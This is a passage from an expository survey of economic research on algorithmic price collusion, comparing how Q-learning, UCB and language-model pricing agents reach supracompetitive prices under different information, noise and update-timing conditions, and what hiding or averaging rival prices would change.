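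With a last-price state, more output makes a low price more likely by the same amount whatever the previous state, so it raises the probability of entering the low-price state exactly as much as it reduces the probability of leaving it. The two S terms therefore cancel, only |b| = 1/2 remains, and the competitive output is stable. With a direction-switching state, more output makes a switch more likely from either state, so the two terms add together. In a market with b = −1/2, the competitive output then becomes unstable once δ × k × (S_AB + S_BA) exceeds 1.5.

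The simulation is consistent with this theory, even though its agents saw only the last price and still earned 76 per cent of the available gain. Possnig's stability result covers any finite number of price bands, so it seems to apply to the 37 prices in that market. But stability only means that learners have some chance of ending at the competitive output, and they may end elsewhere if another equilibrium exists. Possnig proves that no other symmetric equilibrium exists when agents distinguish just two price levels with a single cutoff, in markets of the kind where a direction-switching state supports collusion. That proof does not extend to 37 levels. The fading punishment needs many levels, because agents use the exact price to judge how far the price war has progressed. An agent that knew only whether the price was high or low could not adjust its response in this way. The natural test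 would be to give agents coarser price signals, which Calvano and colleagues did not try.

The algorithms also differ, because Possnig assumes that the learners' estimates become accurate over time, while Q-learning agents with a fixed learning rate can stop with errors in their tables. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that such errors can keep prices high even when agents see all of last round's prices. If the tables start at zero, there is a positive probability that every agent charges the same high price throughout exploration, never learns that undercutting is profitable, and keeps that price forever. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the agents happen to try. Their lower bound on the probability counts only the case where every agent charges the same high price throughout exploration, so it does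 not show how common lasting high prices are.

Other learning rules lead to much stronger predictions. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that form beliefs about their rivals' strategies and respond to those beliefs. The sellers keep their own strategies fixed for many rounds, then test their beliefs against noisy public reports of each seller's output. A seller draws a new belief if its current one fails the test. It may also draw a new one after a pass, but is less likely to the more it expects to earn.

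The seller earning the least is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement, and the market spends most of its time in arrangements where the lowest-earning seller earns as much as possible. If sellers are patient enough, have long enough memories and receive accurate enough reports, every outcome that persists in the long run gives each seller more than the lowest competitive profit. For identical sellers, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

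Wang and Wu also prove that remembering more past reports never lowers the least profitable seller's expected profit in the outcomes that learning selects. In the Q-learning simulation, a richer state reduced profits when there were no shocks. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes where learning ends up given unlimited rounds, as mistakes and exploration become vanishingly rare. A richer state means a bigger table, which hurts agents that have a limited number of rounds to fill it. The sellers in the theorem also get a separate report on each rival, which reveals more than a single market price does.

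Whether a given signal permits collusion thus depends on the learning rule. Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, finds that for sellers that set prices, it also depends on the market, and applies that analysis to limits on the data that algorithms may use.

### When sellers can see demand

If Green and Porter's sellers knew the level of demand, they could subtract its effect from the price to work out what their rivals had produced, and slumps would not be a problem. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied price-setting Q-learning agents that get demand information from a common third party. At high discount factors, the agents used collusive strategies to sustain the same supracompetitive price whether demand was strong or weak.

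If only one seller could see demand, it could cheat undetected in the quantity-setting market. Suppose both sellers produce 75, the uninformed one retaliates whenever the price falls below 140, and the informed one learns the level of demand before choosing its output. Whenever demand is strong, the informed seller can raise its output to 95. The price is then 140, the same price the uninformed seller sees when demand is weak and both produce 75. The uninformed seller can't do the same, because its rival can work out exactly how much it produced. Demand data from a third party could therefore make high prices harder to sustain if only some sellers bought it, and easier if all of them did.

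### When noise produces high profits by itself

In the simulation of Calvano and colleagues, noise made collusion less profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that noise can also make it more profitable. Their agents are speculators who know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much of it to trade. They can all earn more by trading cautiously, because trading heavily on what they know moves the price towards the asset's true value and shrinks their profits. Each agent's only information about the previous round is the asset's value and price. The price also reflects the orders of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

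When there was little noise and prices followed the asset's value only loosely, the agents learned a strategy like Green and Porter's. They traded cautiously until the price moved far from its expected level, then traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders could sustain high profits with this strategy under the same conditions.

They also prove that rational traders could not do so in markets where there is a lot of noise or prices follow value closely. The traders must be able to monitor each other through the price, but their orders must not move it so much that it reveals what they know. In those markets, the Q-learning agents did not learn to retaliate but still earned supracompetitive profits.

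Dou and colleagues trace these profits to a bias in learning. An agent that trades aggressively and has bad luck lowers its estimate of aggressive trading and may stop trying it, in which case it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. After good luck it keeps trading aggressively, and later results correct the estimate. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than estimates that are too high. This bias affects aggressive trades most because their payoffs vary most, so all the agents end up cautious. Similar errors can keep prices high among stateless agents.

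Less noise raises profits when retaliation sustains them, but lowers them when learning errors do. More patience also raises profits under retaliation, but makes little difference under learning errors. A regulator that made the market price a worse signal could therefore weaken retaliation and strengthen the learning errors. However, Dou and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept, and all their agents use the same algorithm with the same settings.

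Their distinction between retaliation and learning errors raises doubt about why the quantity-setting agents had a profit gain of 72 per cent under larger shocks. The agents' average strategy was almost flat at high prices and sloped only slightly at low ones, so they barely punished anything except large falls in price. Learning errors could therefore account for some of the gain. However, profits in that market fell as the noise grew, as Dou and colleagues observed where agents retaliated. Varying the agents' patience would help to identify the cause, but Calvano and colleagues report results for this market only at a discount factor of 0.95.

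### Cartels that are better off knowing less

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2018 that even perfectly rational sellers can profit from seeing less, in cartels whose members stay out of each other's home markets. Suppose two cement makers have each agreed to sell only in their own region. If one invades, the other soon notices from its own lost sales, without needing data on its rival's prices. Such data would mainly help a firm that was thinking of invading, by showing it when the other region was most profitable and what price it would have to beat. Keeping prices and sales private denies a potential invader that help without making an invasion harder to detect.

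The argument applies when sellers can detect cheating from their own results, and when rivals' prices or sales change in ways that a cheater could exploit. The simulation by Calvano and colleagues doesn't fit either condition well. Its two sellers supply the same market and rely on the shared price to detect cheating. The version without shocks, where seeing less raised profits, also has no swings in demand for a cheater to exploit. Smaller tables or simpler strategies explain the higher profits better. But if firms have divided up a market by region or customer, a rule that hid rivals' prices could make the arrangement more stable.

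## Learning sellers that see only their own profit

If a rule hid every trace of rivals' behaviour, including the market price, pricing software would have little to learn from except its own prices and profits. Such an agent can't store a strategy for punishing a rival's price cut. Economists usually trace supracompetitive prices either to threats or to a seller that fails to maximise its profit, though Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question this view in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. The usual view implies that competent agents that can't make threats should learn to undercut each other. Yet the memoryless sellers in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study ended up charging high prices, and later work traces such prices to mistakes that the agents make together.

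### How two agents' mistakes line up

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses a simple market in which two sellers with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. The number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price. They buy all of them from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each seller earns 1 a round if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If one charges 0.5 while the other charges 2, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. A seller therefore earns more at the low price whatever its rival charges, which makes the low price the competitive one.

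Suppose both agents are stateless and give no weight to future profit. Each keeps two values, one per price. After each round, an agent moves the value of the price it charged a fifth of the way towards the profit it earned and leaves the other value unchanged. The table shows an invented run that starts with both agents charging the high price. In round 1, agent A tries the low price at random, and after that each agent charges whichever price has the higher value.

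| Round | A charges | B charges | A's values afterwards (low, high) | B's values afterwards (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.950, 1.000 | 0.950, 1.000 |
| 1 | low | high | 1.010, 1.000 | 0.950, 0.800 |
| 2 | low | low | 0.933, 1.000 | 0.885, 0.800 |
| 3 | high | low | 0.933, 0.800 | 0.958, 0.800 |
| 4 | low | low | 0.871, 0.800 | 0.891, 0.800 |
| 5 | low | low | 0.822, 0.800 | 0.838, 0.800 |
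| 6 | low | low | 0.783, 0.800 | 0.795, 0.800 |
| 7 | high | high | 0.783, 0.840 | 0.795, 0.840 |

A's trial earns A a profit and leaves B with nothing, so both agents prefer the low price in round 2. In round 3, A alone returns to the high price and earns nothing. From then on both charge the low price, and its value falls towards 0.625 with each round. The value of the high price stays at 0.8 because neither agent charges it. After round 6, the low price is worth less than 0.8 to both agents, so both raise their prices in round 7, although neither has seen what the other charged.

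The agents experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates move together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling. Each agent's estimate of the high price's value reflects rounds when both charged it, and the agents rarely find out how badly it does against a low price. Charging the high price against a low one three times in a row would reduce that estimate from 1 to 0.51. That is below 0.625, so the agent would no longer return to the high price by choice.

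More random trials can therefore break the coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for a game in which two players each keep 2 dollars or put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but both do better if both invest. For agents that start with equal values, coupling can last only if the probability of a random trial is below

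1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 the threshold is two-thirds, but researchers typically use values of 10 per cent or less. Below the threshold, some starting values still lead both agents to keep their money, and others lead them to invest between half and all of the time. Agents that start with different values behave chaotically, but in simulations their average behaviour is similar.

The run in the table looks like a price war to an outside observer. A cuts its price, B follows, and both later return to the high price. The cut lowers A's earnings over the first six rounds from 6 to 3.75. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that an observer could not tell such a market from one where sellers monitor each other imperfectly and punish price cuts. Experimenters could tell the two apart by switching learning off and then forcing a price cut, because a stateless agent would then charge the same price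 whatever its rival did.

Coupling also requires the agents to change course at nearly the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos find that coupling disappears when sellers update at different times.

### Learning from prices not charged

The agents in the table would escape if they also updated the value of the price they did not charge. In round 2, A could work out that the high price would have earned nothing against B's low price, and lower that price's value. Each further round at the low price would bring the value closer to zero. In Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis of the two-price market, agents that do this always end up at the low price.

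*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) simulates this difference in a market with 100 possible prices up to 10. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 a unit. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper seller, or split it evenly if prices are equal. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, and the monopoly price is 10. The agents are stateless and ignore future profit. They always charge the price with the highest value, but their values start at random levels between 10 and 20, above any profit they could earn. The first time an agent charges a price, it therefore earns less than that price's value and moves on to another.

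Agents that revised only the price they charged settled at a median price of 8.34 over 100 runs, and never below 5.06. Agents that revised every price settled at 2.13 in all 100 runs. They took about 105 rounds to settle, while the slowest run of the other agents took 4,600. On a scale where 0 per cent is the profit at 2.13 and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit, the median price of 8.34 gives a profit gain of about 79 per cent.

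High prices last in this market because agents that charge the same price are more likely to stay there when that price is high. Neither agent changes its price again if half the market at that price earns each more than the value either assigns to any other price. Matching at 2.13 earns each seller only 0.065, which rarely exceeds the values for other prices, but matching at 8.89 earns each 3.45. In one run, the agents matched prices 22 times before they settled at 8.89.

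An agent needs its rival's price and a model of demand to calculate exactly what other prices would have earned. A rule that hid rivals' prices would take away the first. Asker and colleagues therefore also tried agents that knew only their own sales and that customers do not buy more at a higher price. For example, an agent that sells half a unit at a price of 5 could have earned at most 2 at a price of 6, so it lowers its estimate for that price if the estimate is above 2. Final prices among these agents ranged from 2.03 to 3.84, with a median of 2.13.

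A longer study by the same economists, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), adds agents that see last round's prices and take future profit into account. The table gives median prices with two sellers. The market in the lower row has only 25 possible prices, and its highest competitive price is 2.51.

| | Revise only the price charged | Revise other prices using own sales | Revise all prices using the rival's price and demand |
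|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no weight on future profit | 8.34 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| See last round's prices, discount factor 0.95 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 6.25 |

Seeing a rival's price affects prices in two opposite ways. It helps an agent correct its estimates, which lowers prices, as the table shows from left to right. It also lets a patient agent base its next price on what its rival did, and prices are higher in the lower row. Memory without patience made little difference. Among agents that revised only the price they charged, those that saw last round's prices but ignored future profit had a median of 8.75, so most of the increase in this group occurs without any threat of retaliation.

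Asker and colleagues also reproduce Waltman and Kaymak's results for sellers that choose quantities, and find that the way agents update their estimates matters there too. Adding sellers also makes supracompetitive pricing less common. Among stateless agents that updated only their estimate for the price they charged, prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two sellers, 71.5 per cent of runs with three, 19.9 per cent with four and 0.1 per cent with ten.

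### Sellers that price as if they were alone

Much research on commercial pricing treats the seller as a monopolist that experiments with prices to learn how customers respond. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, study two competitors that both do this. Each sees only its own profit, plus random noise, and attributes any effect of the other's price to that noise.

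Their agents use an upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. In its basic form, the agent charges the price with the highest

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the agent has charged that price. The second term favours prices that the agent has seldom tried. A monopolist that used this method would eventually find its best price. Apart from breaking ties, it involves no random trials, so two sellers with similar records tend to make similar choices. The main simulations use a version that also takes account of how much profits vary.

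In the simulated market, a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r

units at no cost. The competitive price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8. Suppose the two sellers' price experiments happen to coincide, so that r always equals p. Each seller then observes sales of 0.48 − 0.3p. A price rise appears to lose only a third as many customers as it would if the rival's price stayed put, because the rival's price has risen too. The best price for a monopolist with that demand is 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.8, the joint monopoly price.

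If the experiments are uncorrelated, each seller estimates the true slope of 0.9 and treats the effect of its rival's average price as a fixed part of demand. Its best price is then (0.48 + 0.6 × the rival's average price)/1.8, and when both sellers price this way, they settle at 0.4. Ignoring a competitor is therefore harmless in this example unless the experiments are correlated. Hansen and colleagues describe this algebra as almost correct intuition, because it assumes a correlation that the algorithms themselves have to produce.

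The amount of noise determines how high prices end up. Hansen and colleagues varied the maximum noise from ±0.1 to ±10, in a market where each seller earns about 0.19 a round at the monopoly price. They ran the agents for two million rounds and analysed the last thousand. Prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.4 when there was a lot of noise, and from 0.8 when there was little. As the noise fell, the share of runs in which the two sellers' prices ended within a cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 per cent.

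Two further tests support correlation as the cause. When the agents instead chose a random price 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise the price with the highest average profit, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other matched its price instantly, prices were at the monopoly level whatever the noise. As expected, median prices reached 0.76 in some settings where the noise shrank during a run, but stayed between 0.44 and 0.53 where it grew.

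Noise lowers prices here by separating the two sellers' experiments. Among the traders that Dou and colleagues studied, more noise instead raised profits, because bad luck discouraged agents from trading aggressively. A regulator that made sellers' information noisier could therefore reduce one kind of learning error and worsen another.

Correlated experiments also depend on the sellers using similar software. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested several algorithms that learn from their own profits. Prices stayed high only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB. Prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms, and the effect of UCB was much weaker with more than three sellers. The paper also proves that a large class of algorithms, those that almost never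 choose a price whose average past profit is clearly below another's, reaches the competitive price, or one next to it, in several standard markets.

This seems to conflict with spontaneous coupling, which persists despite a lot of random exploration. The difference probably comes from how the agents average their profits. The randomly exploring agents in Hansen and colleagues' test give every past round equal weight, so a few bad rounds barely change an estimate based on thousands. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents use a fixed learning rate, which gives recent rounds the most weight, so a short spell of low prices is enough to make both agents raise their prices again.

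### Failed learning or collusion?

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this collusion. Abada and Lambin (2023), as summarised by Chica and colleagues, attribute the seemingly collusive outcomes of Q-learning agents to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reports that Abada and Lambin's simulations also suggest that the collusive outcomes disappear when exploration exceeds a certain limit.

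Calvano and his co-authors replied to a 2021 version of Asker and colleagues' paper with *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). They accept that failed learning can produce spurious collusion, but deny that it explains their own results. They argue that Asker and colleagues' agents explore differently from those in the earlier literature. High starting values push Asker and colleagues' agents mechanically from one price to the next, while the earlier agents try prices at random. Calvano and his co-authors maintain that the earlier agents collude genuinely, even though they update only their estimate for the price they just charged.

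In the 2023 version of Asker and colleagues' paper, the stateless agents also tried prices at random for 10,000 rounds, with a probability that fell over time. When that probability fell almost to zero, the median final price was 8.03. When it was still 40 per cent at the end, and agents had charged every price at least 48 times, the median was 4.15. More exploration removed much of the price increase, as Abada and Lambin's explanation implies, but about a third remained. That third can't be genuine collusion, because the agents had no memory.

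The test doesn't contradict Calvano and colleagues' main claim, which is about patient agents that see past prices. With changed learning settings, their stateless agents reached a profit gain of only 18.5 per cent, against about 79 per cent for those of Asker and colleagues. The markets also differ, as one has differentiated products and the other identical ones. Still, the gap suggests that the share of spurious collusion depends heavily on how thoroughly the agents explore.

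The proofs in *Learning to Charge More* by Chica and colleagues, where agents see last round's prices, support this reading. Once exploration stops, agents keep charging a high price if two conditions hold. The high price must have the highest estimated value in the states they are in, and no other price may have an estimated value above what the high price would earn if they charged it forever. Neither condition requires that undercutting be unprofitable. If exploration was short, the second condition can hold because the agents never learned what undercutting earns, in which case the outcome is spurious. After long exploration, the condition reflects what they have learned about the consequences of undercutting, including any retaliation, so the same outcome can be genuine.

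Chica and colleagues trace the short-exploration case back to Rothschild (1974), who showed that even a lone seller that experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price, because it learns about a price only by charging it. For competing sellers, Chica and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of such a lock-in. With two sellers and 15 prices, this bound is at most 1 in 50,625, though the true probability may be much larger.

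A high price can also persist when no seller would punish a rival for undercutting it. Chica and colleagues describe "naive collusion", in which every agent charges the high price whatever happened in the last round, so a test that looks for punishment would not detect it. This is not an equilibrium unless the high price is already competitive, because a seller could otherwise profit by undercutting its rivals.

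The distinction may not matter to customers. Abada and co-authors argue in a 2024 paper, which Bichler and colleagues quote, that the harm comes from the high prices, not from the rules or learning methods behind them. But the distinction does affect how long prices are likely to stay high. At the median price of 8.34 in Asker and colleagues' market, each seller earns 3.17 a round. A seller that cut its price one step to 8.24 would take the whole market and earn 6.24 a round until its rival responded. An owner who noticed this would have a strong reason to change the software.

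Conjeaud's results suggest that owners who choose their software carefully would not necessarily end up at the competitive outcome. In his model, two owners each choose how often a stateless Q-learning agent explores, and each earns their agent's long-run average profit. If only one agent explores, the other settles on the competitive price and earns more than the competitive profit, because the exploring agent sometimes tries higher prices at random. If neither explores, both earn more than the competitive profit. An owner can therefore always beat the competitive profit by choosing an agent that never explores, so both owners must earn more than the competitive profit in any equilibrium.

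In simulations, the owners had their agents explore more than would have maximised the owners' joint profit. An agent that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and can exploit a rival that learns more slowly. This competition between owners lowered profits but did not eliminate collusion.

### What hiding rivals' prices would change

A rule that hid rivals' prices would not change the behaviour of software that already ignores them. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4 per cent of sellers in a study of best-selling Amazon products used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. They also argue that the price correlations in the Amazon data are consistent with their simulations. If some sellers charge high prices because their experiments coincide, the experiments would still coincide under such a rule. Greater variety in sellers' software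 might do more to prevent this.

The rule would stop retaliation by agents that use it, but how far prices fell would depend on what those agents then learned from their own profits. If they explored prices thoroughly at random, as in Calvano and colleagues' market, most of the extra profit could disappear. With the mechanical exploration in Asker and colleagues' market, the median price would fall only from 10 to 8.34. Sellers in a real market have reason to keep exploration short, because every random price may lose them money.

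The rule could raise prices if sellers use rivals' prices to work out what they would have earned at other prices. Stateless agents in Asker and colleagues' market charged 2.13 when they could do this and 8.34 when they learned only from the price they charged. Agents that made good use of their own sales figures also charged a median of 2.13, so the higher prices are avoidable, but only if the software's designer makes up for the missing data.

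Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a market's designer can prevent coupling by giving agents enough feedback to evaluate the actions they did not take, which is nearly the opposite of hiding rivals' prices. They also point to earlier simulations of first-price auctions in which extra feedback restored competition. But patient agents could use the same information to retaliate. In Asker and colleagues' market, agents that used rivals' prices for both purposes still charged a median of 6.25.

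A more precise rule could let software use rivals' past prices as evidence about demand but forbid it from making its next price depend directly on them. An agent with a single state adds the same estimate of future profit to every price, so even a patient one would compare prices only by what they earn in the current round. If it revised all its values correctly, it would have no reason to settle above the competitive price in this market. Authorities would have to inspect the software itself to enforce this rule, whereas to enforce a ban on the data they would only need to check the software's inputs.

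## Current, averaged or no rival prices when sellers update at different times

A platform or regulator could publish average prices instead of showing pricing software every rival price or none. Conjeaud and colleagues compare agents that see a rival's current price, its average price or nothing, using the same logit market as Calvano and colleagues. They also drop the assumption, made in most earlier simulations, that sellers change prices either all at once or in strict turns. Online sellers often reprice when stock runs low or visits to their website surge, which can happen to one seller and not the other. The effect of each kind of information depended heavily on the timing of price changes.

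### Random clocks and three kinds of information

Each of the two sellers has a clock that rings at random moments. The chance that it rings in the next minute doesn't depend on when it last rang, and both clocks ring equally often on average. When a seller's clock rings, that seller chooses a new price, and with probability q the other seller does so at the same moment. Customers keep buying at the posted prices between updates.

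At q = 0 the sellers update independently and almost never at the same time, while at q = 1 they always update together, as in the standard simulations. In between, a fraction 2q/(1 + q) of each seller's updates happens at the same time as the rival's, which is two-thirds at q = 0.5. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest several things q could represent in real markets, such as the share of repricing events that affect both sellers, or a choice made by a platform that processes all price changes.

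Agents in the first condition are stateless. In the second, an agent's state is its own last price and its rival's average price since the agent's last update, rounded to the nearest available price. In the third, the state is the agent's own last price and its rival's price at the time of the update. The last two conditions use tables of the same size, so a difference between them can't come from table size, which complicated the comparison in the quantity-setting market.

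An average can hide a rival's price cut. Suppose a rival charges 1.79 for the first three-fifths of the time since the agent's last update, then drops to 1.56. The agent sees 1.70, as if the rival had charged that price throughout. But if the rival hasn't changed its price since the agent's last update, the average equals the current price. The two are equal in at least (1 + q)/2 of updates, which is half when the sellers update independently. At q = 1 they are always equal, so the second and third conditions become identical.

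### Without any rival prices

Conjeaud and colleagues gave the stateless agents 20 possible prices and a fixed rate of random exploration, and ran each combination of q and exploration rate 100 times. They measured profit gain on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. Because the agents can charge only these 20 prices, some competitive outcomes have a profit gain of up to 4.3 per cent, so the paper counts any gain below that as competitive.

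When updates were independent, profits were close to the competitive level. At a given exploration rate, profits rose as updates became more simultaneous. More exploration lowered profits at first, as in Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis of spontaneous coupling. But very high exploration rates raised profits again, because agents that often choose at random often choose high prices.

The two-price example from the previous section shows why timing matters. After round 6, both agents are about to raise their prices. Suppose instead that only A updates, and B stays at the low price until A's next update. A earns nothing, and its value for the high price drops from 0.8 to 0.64. B takes the whole market, which raises its value for the low price. After a second failed attempt, A would choose the high price only at random.

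To test this explanation, Conjeaud and colleagues changed the timing partway through a run. Two stateless agents, each choosing between a high and a low price, first updated simultaneously 100,000 times, exploring 20 per cent of the time. They alternated between spells of high and low prices, and the frequent high spells kept up their estimates of both prices' values. After the switch to independent updates, the estimates fell steadily, and the agents ended up charging the low price most of the time. An unlucky start can't explain the decline, because the agents had been reaching high prices until the switch. The researchers present only one run, which they describe as representative.

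Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that high prices among stateless agents are unlikely in retail markets, though possible in repeated auctions, where everyone bids at once. This would remove the worry that, when rivals' prices are hidden, software that sees only its own profits might still drift to high prices. But Conjeaud and colleagues tested only stateless agents that never stop exploring, not agents that explore briefly and then lock in a high price, as in the studies by Asker and colleagues and by Chica and colleagues. In Siegieda's simulations, where sellers took turns setting prices and one seller saw no prices, prices still ended well above the competitive level in about a quarter of runs.

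### With average or current prices

For agents that see prices, Conjeaud and colleagues used 15 price levels, a discount factor of 0.95 and exploration that fades almost to zero. They did ten runs for each value of q, with longer runs at low q so that each agent always made about a million updates. Exploration faded two and a half times as fast as in the main setting of Calvano and colleagues. When updates were simultaneous, an agent therefore visited each cell through random choices only about eight times, compared with 20 in the earlier study.

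The paper reports the results for these agents in charts and describes them in words. The table combines them with those for stateless agents.

| What each agent sees | Profits with independent updates | Profits with simultaneous updates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About competitive | Often above competitive, depending on exploration |
| Rival's average price since own last update | Slightly above random pricing | High |
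| Rival's current price | Very high | High |

Agents that saw current prices earned high profits at every value of q, but agents that saw averages did so only when updates were nearly simultaneous. Simultaneous updates make the average reveal the current price.

Two sellers that picked prices from this grid at random would charge, on average, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and their profit gain would be about 40 per cent. Agents that saw averaged rival prices therefore charged much less than agents that saw current ones, but still more than the competitive price. When updates were independent, agents that saw averages also earned more than stateless agents, which saw no rival prices. That comparison is rough, because the stateless agents had a different price grid and explored differently.

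### Comparing reactions to a price cut

To test whether the agents had learned to retaliate, Conjeaud and colleagues repeatedly forced one trained agent to cut its price to a random lower level, then recorded both agents' next 30 price updates. They did the same with agents that had updated only once, whose behaviour still reflected random starting values. If training had taught the agents a common way to respond, the trained agents' reactions should resemble each other more than they resemble the untrained agents' reactions.

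Two pairs of agents may follow the same pattern at different speeds. If one pair returns to high prices after four updates and another after seven, their reactions would look quite different in a step-by-step comparison. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two price paths to match them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. When agents updated prices simultaneously, the average distance was about 13 between two trained reactions and 22 between a trained and an untrained one.

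A clustering program then grouped similar reactions without labels showing which came from trained agents. The researchers scored its groups against the true labels, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. When agents saw current prices, the program consistently separated the reactions of trained and untrained agents, even if the agents updated independently. When agents saw averages and updated independently, it could hardly separate them. Random timing alone can't explain that failure, because the timing was just as random for agents that saw current prices.

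A high score shows that trained agents share a pattern, but that pattern need not be punishment, because agents that ignored the cut and kept charging the same high price would also resemble each other. In the paper's examples, however, trained agents lower their prices after a cut and later raise them again. The researchers also mapped which pair of prices follows each pair in a smaller market with four prices. With simultaneous updates, most departures from the usual high prices led to a pair of low prices and then back to the high ones. The map for current prices and independent updates was similar but less clear, while the map for averages and independent updates had two pairs where prices settled, both with low profits. Each map comes from a single run. The researchers don't calculate whether the forced cuts lost money for the agent that made them, so their test can't show whether the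 reactions deter cuts.

### Would publishing averages lower prices?

Conjeaud and colleagues propose that platforms able to control what pricing software sees should disclose statistics aggregated over time instead of competitors' current prices. The best evidence for this is the large gap between the two conditions when sellers update independently, because the market, learning method and table size are the same in both. Klein's turn-taking agents, which also see the rival's current price and never update together, support the case against disclosing current prices, since they usually ended up colluding.

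The researchers did only ten runs for each value of q, compared with the 1,000 that Calvano and colleagues used for each setting. If profit gains varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of ten would have a standard error of about 6 points. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish near-monopoly profits from random pricing, but too large to establish how simultaneous updates must be before agents that see averages start to collude. According to the paper's appendix, the price-cut test uses about 50 trained reactions per value of q, all from the same ten pairs of agents. The researchers also tried only one learning rate and one exploration schedule for agents that see prices.

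Retaliation seems to be hard to learn from averaged prices but still possible. With independent updates, rounding would hide a cut from 1.79 to 1.56 at the rival's next update only if the cut came in roughly the last tenth of the averaging period. Patient sellers can sustain high prices even if they miss far more cuts than that. In *Reasoning About 'When' Instead of 'What'*, a theoretical paper, firms observe prices perfectly but only at independent random moments, so they notice some price changes late or never. The threat of a return to competition can still sustain collusion, although the firms in this model can also talk to each other. Software that learned better than these Q-learning agents might therefore collude even if it saw only averages.

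The proposal also depends on how often sellers update. In the simulation, both update equally often, and the averaging period starts at the agent's own last update. If one seller updated ten times as often as its rival, and independently of it, the rival's price would be unchanged since the seller's last update 10 times out of 11, and the average would then equal the rival's current price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that they set prices at different regular intervals, and that the faster ones appeared to use automated rules based on rivals' prices.

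A platform could average prices over a fixed period instead. But if it published a rolling 24-hour average every hour, software could multiply the latest change in the average by 24 to find the difference between a rival's newest price and its price a day earlier. Customers also need current prices to compare offers, and software can collect whatever a website shows them. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest regulating the automated collection of prices, to keep them from sellers' software without hiding them from customers.

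Other assumptions limit how far the three results apply to real markets. A million updates would take almost two years at one a minute and 114 years at one an hour. *Artificial Collusion*, a study of Q-learning published in *Management Science*, finds that these agents learn collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. It also criticizes the simulations for committing competitors to the same algorithm from the start. In the simulations behind the three results here, both sellers also use the same algorithm, costs and demand never change, and no third seller can enter.

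Partial information can also raise profits. Wang and Ye always let agents see each other's last prices. They tested a rule under which a third party reported high demand truthfully but sometimes reported low demand as high. At the best misreporting rate, profits were higher than under full disclosure at every discount factor tested. The reports concerned demand, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on averaged prices, but it is a reason to test a statistic before publishing it.

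Conjeaud and colleagues also suggest adding random variation to the times at which sellers can update, and they criticise a Western Australian scheme that makes petrol stations change their prices simultaneously once a day. For the market where sellers take turns, Klein instead recommends making them update at exactly the same time and keeping past prices out of their software. Agents under Klein's rule would be stateless and synchronised, which are the conditions in which Conjeaud and colleagues found spontaneous coupling. However, random timing did little to lower profits when agents could see current prices. Averaging also fails to hide a rival's exact prices when updates are synchronised. For example, if a platform published daily averages but let sellers change prices only at midnight, each average would be the price that the rival had charged all day.

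## Language-model sellers that see the full price history

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, so there is strong reason to doubt that they would learn to collude in a real shop. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can start pricing at once, using general knowledge from their training data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of these models in the market of Calvano and colleagues and showed each one its rival's past prices. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, or ten months at one price a day.

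### How a language model sets a price

A language model writes a reply to a text, called a prompt. It retains nothing from one prompt to the next, so the experimenters' software has to send it everything it needs in every period. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each seller's prompt contains its goal, its cost per unit, a price that no customer would exceed, and the notes the model wrote one period earlier. It also contains a table of both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods. The model replies with its reasoning, a price and new notes (one file for plans and one for insights). The software then calculates sales and profits, adds them to the table and starts the next period.

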